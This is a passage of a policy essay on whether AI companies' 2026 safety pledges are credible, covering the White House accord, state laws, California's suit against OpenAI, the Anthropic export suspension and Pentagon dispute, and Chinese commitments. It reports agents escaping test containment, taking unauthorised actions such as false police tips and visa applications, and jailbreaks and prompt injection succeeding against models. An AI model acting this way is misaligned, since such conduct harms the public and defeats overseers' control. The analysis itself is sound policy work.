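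Secondhand accounts can also misreport responses. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi himself, but it came from a newspaper editorial. An American reader who believed that attribution would think Beijing had ruled out cooperation, when its foreign ministry had called for it. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry described the essay as proof of American "technological hegemony", but the Associated Press article on the ABC News site mentions that ministry only in connection with a separate dispute, over an American government advisory that accused Chinese companies of distillation. Officials who rely on press summaries of each other's reactions may respond to statements that nobody with authority made.

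### What had changed by November

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then Anthropic had sold its shares, begun working with embedded evaluators and paused general releases of new advanced models. He proposed legislation including outside audits and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and claimed that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

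Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted this only in part. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages, sometimes does not, and in other cases is forced to act by circumstances. He supported Amodei's position that a federal law should let states go further and leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking only protection from competitors and lawsuits would have had reason to avoid these terms, so they count somewhat against the charge of capture. Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic's safety standard was woefully inadequate.

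The work with evaluators and the pause gave observers who had doubted Amodei's sincerity actions to consider as well as words. Beijing's complaint had not changed since September. Amodei wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he asked Congress for new laws on chips.

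## What governments have done with voluntary pledges

Officials can accept a safety pledge, set deadlines for it, write it into law, or sue the company over it. These choices have consequences for the government as well as the company, so they are better evidence of what officials believe than speeches. The evidence is still imperfect, because a government may have reasons for its choice unrelated to whether it expects the company to keep its word.

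Acceptance is particularly hard to interpret because an administration that opposes regulation may accept a pledge it doesn't believe. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an administration believes a pledge, and a 95% chance that it would accept the pledge if it did. If a disbelieving administration would usually demand a law, and had only a 20% chance of accepting the pledge, acceptance should raise the observer's estimate of belief to 83%. If a disbelieving administration opposed regulation anyway, and had a 90% chance of accepting, the estimate should rise only to 51%.

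The Trump administration is close to the second case. It rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the federal government, as KSL reported. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI rules. Laws can be ambiguous too, since a legislature may bind a company it trusts because it distrusts the company's competitors or next chief executive.

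### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump gave a lunch for more than a dozen technology leaders and then published the 308-word *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. He signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company appears in reports as xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX. According to Common Dreams (2026), the guests also included Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir. None of them signed, although all three companies had made promises to the Biden administration in 2023.

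The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out the four controls that each company should have:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
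- An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The phrase "operating as intended" limits what an audit can establish. If a lab decides to review 1% of its agents' activity and does review 1%, that control is operating as intended, even if an attack begins in the other 99%. The auditor would compare the company's practice with the company's own design, so a weak design could pass.

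Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. When a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, he answered, "I think it's morally binding." He also called it "almost a constitution". A moral obligation can still constrain a company if someone important to the company will punish a breach, and a president can do a company a good deal of harm without a new law. But Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he was seeing, and said it was very hard for somebody to come in and get into such complex models, which, if true, will also make the outside auditors' work hard.

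Two Democrats in Congress attacked the accord at once. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Representative Yvette Clarke expected "more promises made and broken in secret". Both had political reasons to criticise Trump whatever he signed. Criticism from David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, is harder to dismiss as partisan. He told the Associated Press, whose article KSL carried, that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. At that speed, a three-month audit could describe a model the company has already replaced.

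Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, pointed out that the 2023 commitments included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the accord lacks. She also said that self-regulation had consistently failed. That overstates the failure of the 2023 commitments, since Wang and colleagues found public evidence for about half of what they looked for. Unlike the 2023 text, the accord also includes a board committee responsible for making sure the company fixes its faults.

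The two administrations differed most in what they planned to do next. The Biden White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced the 2023 promises together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Zuckerberg likewise called the 2026 accord "a start". But Trump opposes federal legislation, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. A government that is also drafting a law takes less risk in trusting a company's pledge. The Trump administration has less to fall back on if the companies don't keep their word.

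### From signatures to dates

Five days after the signing, Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, would head a White House task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force soon took its first "action", after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It had formally adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

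That month Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional". None of the accord's four controls mentions notifying the government, so within two weeks of the signing, officials were asking for more than the companies had promised.

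On 3 December the task force met representatives of all six companies and agreed on dates with them. The table is based on the White House statement as quoted by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says who is on it and what power it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, but not its findings |
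| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways | Whether the announcement appears and how specific it is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether it met, but not what it concluded |

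The meeting "adds heft to the agreement", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It does so mainly by making some breaches easy to recognise. Before 3 December, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one, but from January it will have missed a deadline it agreed with the government. Outsiders will still learn little about the auditor's quality, because a company can meet the deadline by hiring a poor one.

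By early October, OpenAI was already finalising contracts with outside assessors and Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators, so the accord's December deadline adds little to what those two companies had planned. Nvidia and Musk's company did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the accord. If they meet the deadlines, that will be better evidence that the accord changed what companies do than if OpenAI and Anthropic meet them.

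It is less clear why the administration set the dates. In October the White House did not directly answer a question about how it would monitor the companies. Setting dates two months later suggests that officials cared whether the companies followed through but did not fully trust them to. Officials may have begun to doubt that the companies would act unprompted, or wanted something to show a worried public. The White House announced no penalty for missing a date, and Trump now has a reason to overlook a failure, because acknowledging it would mean admitting that the self-policing he praised had not worked.

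### Promises that became duties

Other governments have written companies' voluntary promises into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, as companies promised at Seoul, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their own frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

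New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society at large, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

| Earlier voluntary promise | Law that made it a duty | Maximum penalty |
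|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | SB 53, which also requires the company to follow it | $1 million per violation |
| Share information about risks (White House, 2023) | RAISE Act, through incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Test models for dangers and guard their weights (White House, 2023) | EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

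For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while a single violation in California could cost at most $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue. The California fine is unlikely to outweigh the gain from launching ahead of a rival. The state penalties will deter such a company mainly if a court counts many violations, or if customers and investors react to the finding that it broke the law.

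SB 53 also leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and give its reasons, but it doesn't need permission. The law therefore makes a company more likely to follow its current policy, but not much less likely to rewrite that policy when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause was a rewrite of this kind.

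Europe went further by publishing a detailed code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that refuse must show this another way. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

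Meta's refusal did not free it from the Act, and it may have objected mostly to the code's chapters on copyright and transparency. But xAI had accepted only the safety chapter, an option Meta did not take. A year later, Meta signed the White House accord, which carries no penalties. Its different responses to the code and the accord are some evidence of which promises it expects to be burdensome.

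Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework and suffered only some embarrassment. It later signed the European code. If the European Commission treats one of its models as posing a systemic risk, Mistral will have to give the Commission a framework, and it could be fined if it has none.

### California's case against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, only days after the White House accord (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The accord clearly did not satisfy him, and he sued on 16 November.

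The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI's safety statements were misleading. It says OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its own internal policies, removed protections from experimental models, and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

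No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major lab had found. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI may have a fair complaint about being singled out among its competitors, but that does not answer the charge that it misdescribed its own precautions.

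The state makes two legal claims, and only one depends on what OpenAI said. It claims that OpenAI misled the public, which California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits. The state generally has to show that people were likely to be deceived, but it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a considerable number of people.

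The size of the penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the state has asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The suit names two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted each of 80 losses of control once, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can also count misleading communications as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the company had sent out so many misleading materials that the total was far larger.

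California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Unlike a fixed fine, this remedy grows with the gain, but it deters fully only if the company is sure to lose in court. Suppose a company makes $100 million from misconduct and has a 50% chance of having to give it up. It would still keep $50 million on average, so the misconduct would be unprofitable only if losing in court also brought a further penalty of more than $100 million.

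A court can also order OpenAI to change its practices and produce documents. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can ask a judge to order it to hand over more. Internal records could show whether the people who wrote OpenAI's assurances knew they were false, which outsiders can almost never learn about a voluntary pledge. Such records seem to exist. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the attack and the company ignored them.

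The suit may also lead companies to disclose less. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. If a company's disclosures can be used against it, a cautious lawyer will advise it to disclose only what the law requires. The state has also tried to deter silence by accusing OpenAI of withholding information and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

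The suit is stronger evidence of what California believes than a critical speech would be, because suing OpenAI risks driving business away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026. Half of that went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and it helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. But Attorney General Rob Bonta does not write the budget, so he may worry less about losing business than the governor would.

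Four non-profit groups have also gone to court. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The five companies are all the signatories of the White House accord except Nvidia. The groups want a court order rather than money, and private plaintiffs cannot collect the civil penalties that California can.

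### How the law treats a broken promise

Under consumer law, a company faces more legal risk when it misstates a fact than when it changes its mind. "We monitor every agent" is true or false on the day the company says it, whereas a company may say "We will pause if the risks grow too large" honestly and later abandon the plan. To prove fraud over such a promise, a plaintiff usually has to show that the company made it without intending to keep it. Governments and rivals are trying to judge that same hidden intention, so the law helps them least with the promises that are hardest to believe.

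This distinction gives the White House accord some legal force, even though it carries no penalties. If a company announces in December that it has hired an auditor when it has not, it has made a false statement of fact. If it tells customers that its controls meet the accord's standards when it knows they do not, a state attorney general or the FTC might act. A company that says it has missed the deadline faces much less legal risk.

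The FTC can already examine such statements. After the White House lunch, it said it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over the dangers their technology may pose to consumers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the commission did not open it out of doubt about the accord. Ferguson, who chairs the commission, also helps lead the task force that supervises the accord. He could back the accord's deadlines with the threat of an investigation, but doing so would expose the failure of an agreement he helps run.

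The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order, at little direct cost, to settle charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. If the FTC obtained a similar order over an AI company's safety statements, the company's next promise on the same subject would be more credible because breaking it could lead to large fines, even if the company's character had not changed.

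States can seek penalties sooner and can also pursue a chief executive personally. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The state alleges deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case is about harm to chatbot users, not escaped agents. But a leader who might have to pay personally has a reason to check a safety claim before repeating it, unless the company has agreed to cover the cost.

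Securities law makes a company liable for materially false statements in its prospectus, but it protects investors and only indirectly the public. Buyers in an initial public offering can recover their losses without proving that the company intended to deceive them. After the offering, investors who sue over a statement usually have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. The law also shields many statements about future plans if the company attaches meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering.

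Courts also distinguish precise claims from expressions of good intent. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard investors over the chief executive's violations of the company's ethics code, because the court considered such codes aspirational. Investors in the coal company Massey Energy obtained a $265 million settlement after alleging that it had misrepresented its safety record before a 2010 mine explosion killed 29 people. An AI company therefore takes little legal risk by saying "We put safety first", but it could take much more by publishing a figure for how often its agents escape. For that reason, an official can treat the precise claim as more credible.

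Companies can limit the risk by warning investors. Duball cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that its models' autonomous abilities could increase the potential for harm. These warnings are only slight evidence that Amodei is sincere. They agree with what he says in public, and a company that regarded the danger as a marketing story would have preferred not to alarm investors, but Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the warnings in either case because leaving out a known risk can lead to a lawsuit.

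### Whether voters add a penalty

Voters could impose an audience cost on a company only indirectly, by punishing politicians who let it break its word. Unlike the respondents in Tomz's experiments, they would have to notice the breach themselves. They would then have to blame an official for tolerating it and care enough to change their vote.

American voters had strong feelings about the AI industry in 2026, but often about issues other than safety pledges. KSL reported that many opposed data centres, and Common Dreams described complaints about electricity bills, polluted water and lost jobs. A voter who objects to a data centre will object whether or not its owner kept a promise to hire an auditor. This anger may lead to regulation, but it gives a company no reason to keep its pledges.

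Attorneys general can tie public anger more closely to a particular company's conduct. Voters elect them in California and Florida, and they can sue without waiting for a legislature. Bonta is a Democrat and his Florida counterpart, James Uthmeier, is a Republican, so companies cannot count on one party to protect them. Both men may have hoped that suing OpenAI would be popular, but Bonta filed his case 13 days after the November elections, too late to win him votes that year.

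## How pledges are read across national borders

California could sue OpenAI because OpenAI does business there. A ministry in Paris or Beijing has less leverage over an American lab, and it also has to consider whether the US government will interfere, which a Californian official can mostly ignore. That government may forbid even a sincere and competent lab to keep its promises abroad, or punish it for keeping them. In 2026 it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models and blacklisted the company over a limit Anthropic refused to drop.

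### The June suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general customers and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

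The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that administration officials complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have responded badly to a minor flaw in its safeguards.

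On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments.

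America's allies had no better access than anyone else. Anthropic had been in talks to give Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, days before the order. The EU then had to take the matter up with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). When the British government asked for an exception, it was told there was "zero chance". Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never before been on "the side that actually has to face the kill switch".

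Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, disputed that description in *The Anthropic episode*. He argued that the order may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or a disproportionate one, but was not a deliberate move against Europe or other allies. The facts mostly support him, since the order did not affect Anthropic's older models, disrupted American customers as well, and lasted 18 days. But a European hospital that loses its software suffers the same harm whether or not anyone meant to hurt Europe, so its government has to plan for another interruption.

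### What a state's veto does to a promise

How much state power affects a pledge's credibility depends on what the company promised. Suppose a lab promises a European agency early access to each new model. If the agency is 90% sure that the lab will want to keep the promise, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the US government will allow it, then it should put the chance of getting access at 63%. Even if the lab fully convinced the agency of its sincerity, that would rise only to 70%, because the US government could still block access.

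A promise to hold a dangerous model back is different, because the US government could enforce it. If there is a 50% chance that the lab will hold back by choice, and a 20% chance that the government will stop it if it does not, the chance of restraint is 60%. In June the government in effect took a model off the market three days after release, over a flaw that the developer considered minor. This should reassure a foreign state that fears reckless American companies only a little, because the US government also wants those companies to stay ahead. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model and to strengthen American leadership in AI.

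Government involvement also makes a company's own conduct harder to interpret. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, and Sam Altman said publicly that the process was not optimal. Outsiders could therefore learn little from the release about what OpenAI would have sacrificed for safety by itself.

The same power applies to foreign evaluators. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but an order covering all foreign nationals meant they could not continue. The Commerce Department can therefore stop a lab, at short notice, from keeping a promise to admit foreign assessors.

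After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to models with new capabilities relevant to national security, computing power for government research, and its reports on hostile users before publishing them. It also called for rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers and might become a template for global coordination. An official in London may welcome these promises, but one in Beijing will probably see a company moving closer to American intelligence agencies. China could therefore trust Anthropic less because of the same cooperation that makes Washington trust it more.

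### The Pentagon and the limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over a promise about how customers may use its models. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asked the company to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and it refused. In March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. According to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a chronology in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, the designation ended Anthropic's military contracts and stopped other defence contractors from using its technology in their work for the department. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure.

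The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The Pentagon was therefore worried because Anthropic's commitment seemed sincere, and would not have had this worry about a company that would quietly drop its limits when asked.

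The ruling could affect other labs too. By the time of the decision, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of almost any developer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

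Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

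Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will keep its stated limits, even under pressure from its own government. But a foreign defence ministry mainly wants to know what the American military will do, which Anthropic cannot promise anything about. Patell and Guest note that Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon awards alongside Anthropic in 2025, so the military has other suppliers. The military also kept using Claude in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic broke down, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That use may not have broken either of the company's limits, which still allow a lot of military work.

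Anthropic and the Pentagon describe the company's limits differently. Anthropic says they cover autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. A foreign official who heard only Michael would think Anthropic had promised far more than it says it has.

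The dispute also counts against the view, expressed by one Chinese researcher in response to Amodei's September essay, that an American AI company is an instrument of national strategy, since governments do not usually blacklist their own instruments. But the evidence may not change many minds. DeepMind, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. According to research cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers reacted by consistently treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Amodei also signed the White House accord four days after the September ruling, alongside the president whose Pentagon had blacklisted him.

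### Who kept the Seoul promise

The 2024 Seoul commitments allow a comparison between countries because companies from six countries signed the same text with the same deadline. Twenty companies had signed by early 2025. By December 2025, 12 companies, all signatories, had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Headquarters | Signed | Published by December 2025 | Had not published |
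|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
| China | 3 | None | MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai), 01.AI |
| South Korea | 2 | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | Cohere | None |
| France | 1 | None | Mistral |

METR counted only policies on severe risks from the most capable models, so some companies in the last column may have published more general documents. Several of the 12 missed the February 2025 deadline.

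Nine of the 11 American companies published a framework, but none of the three Chinese companies did. If Chinese companies were as likely to publish as American ones, the chance that none of the three would publish is less than 1%. But American companies are an unusual comparison, since the first frameworks came from American labs. Three of the six signatories from the other four countries published, and at that rate the chance would be about one in eight. The table therefore shows a clear gap between American companies and the rest, but it is weak evidence that Chinese companies differ from other non-American ones.

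One explanation for the gap is that Chinese companies disclose less about themselves. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute noted that self-governance and information-sharing are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The institute's 2026 survey only partly supports this explanation. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer it, but neither did xAI or Mistral, according to Axios. Z.ai did answer, even though the questionnaire came from a foreign campaign group, so a custom of silence does not fully explain why it failed to publish a framework.

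Another explanation is that the Chinese state already regulates what American companies promise voluntarily. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) issued a technical document listing 31 risks that providers must test for, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions must be acceptable. These requirements are firmer than anything in the Seoul text. However, most of the 31 risks concern content, such as subversion of the state, discrimination or breach of copyright, while frontier safety frameworks cover risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. A company could pass the Chinese test with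 a model that the Seoul commitments would require it to hold back.

Some signatories may also have stopped building frontier models, which would leave them little use for a framework covering such models. Most of Inflection's staff had moved to Microsoft before the summit, and 01.AI gave up training the very largest models.

The simplest explanation for why some signatories have not published a framework is that they never cared much about the promise. Customs and regulation may explain why a Chinese company would see no need for one, but Zhipu knew about both when it signed in May 2024, and it could have declined, as most Chinese companies did. Its failure to publish is therefore evidence that it does not reliably keep its word, though weaker evidence that its models are unsafe. The same goes for Mistral, which is now subject to European law and has signed the EU's code of practice.

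### Chinese companies' own commitments

Most leading Chinese developers made their main safety pledge at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up teams to manage risks throughout a model's life, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, protect data and computing infrastructure, disclose more about their models' abilities and limits, and support research on the safety of advanced systems.

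Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, compared the pledge with the Seoul text in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). He found the two strikingly similar, despite the rivalry between the countries. The Chinese version mainly lacks Seoul's most demanding promise, to stop if a company cannot keep a model's risks below a set threshold. American companies have since weakened their own versions of that promise, so the practical difference is smaller than a comparison of the texts would suggest.

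The alliance works under a research institute of China's industry ministry. Refusing to sign might have displeased officials whose goodwill a company needs, so even an uncommitted company had good reason to join, and foreign observers can infer little about a company's commitment from its signature. But the same officials could create difficulties for a company that ignored the commitments. Observers should therefore focus less on the signatories' character and more on whether the ministry wants them to comply. The same question applies to the White House accord, since its six signatories also had reasons to please the government.

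More detailed Chinese frameworks followed in 2025, although not from the commercial companies. In July the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets red lines that a model must never cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and American models against these lines. It found that none had crossed a red line and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. It could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Those results are more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

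In September 2025 TC260 and its partners issued a second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control over AI and its misuse to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. This weakens the argument that Chinese regulation ignores such dangers. But the framework is guidance with no penalties, so a company that disregards it risks less than one that fails the content test.

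### How outsiders judge them and how Chinese researchers reply

American officials have mostly judged Chinese models and paid little attention to Chinese promises. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. Nine months later he cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, so Europeans could have applied the same warning to American AI.

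CAISI's findings are good evidence that the model was easy to misuse, but not that DeepSeek broke its word, since the company had promised to test its models, not to reach a particular score. In a paper in *Nature* that month, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and as much better when combined with the filters DeepSeek runs on its own service. Both assessments could be right, because anyone who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere does so without those filters.

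All three Chinese companies did badly in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, but xAI and Mistral scored lower than two of them, so nationality is a poor guide to any one company's score.

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, replied to such criticism from a Chinese perspective in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), an article for TIME. He wrote that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, that research there on the safety of advanced AI had more than doubled in a year, and that regulators had removed over 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. The removals show that Chinese regulators punish companies that break their rules, whereas voluntary American pledges provide no such enforcement. But the removals were part of a campaign aimed largely at consumer abuses such as face-swapping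 and voice-cloning tools, so they are weak evidence of whether regulators would stop a leading company from training a dangerous model.

The Chinese state can also override its companies' promises. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support national intelligence work, and American officials often cite it as a reason to distrust Chinese companies. Since June 2026, European governments have had to consider this risk in companies from outside China as well.

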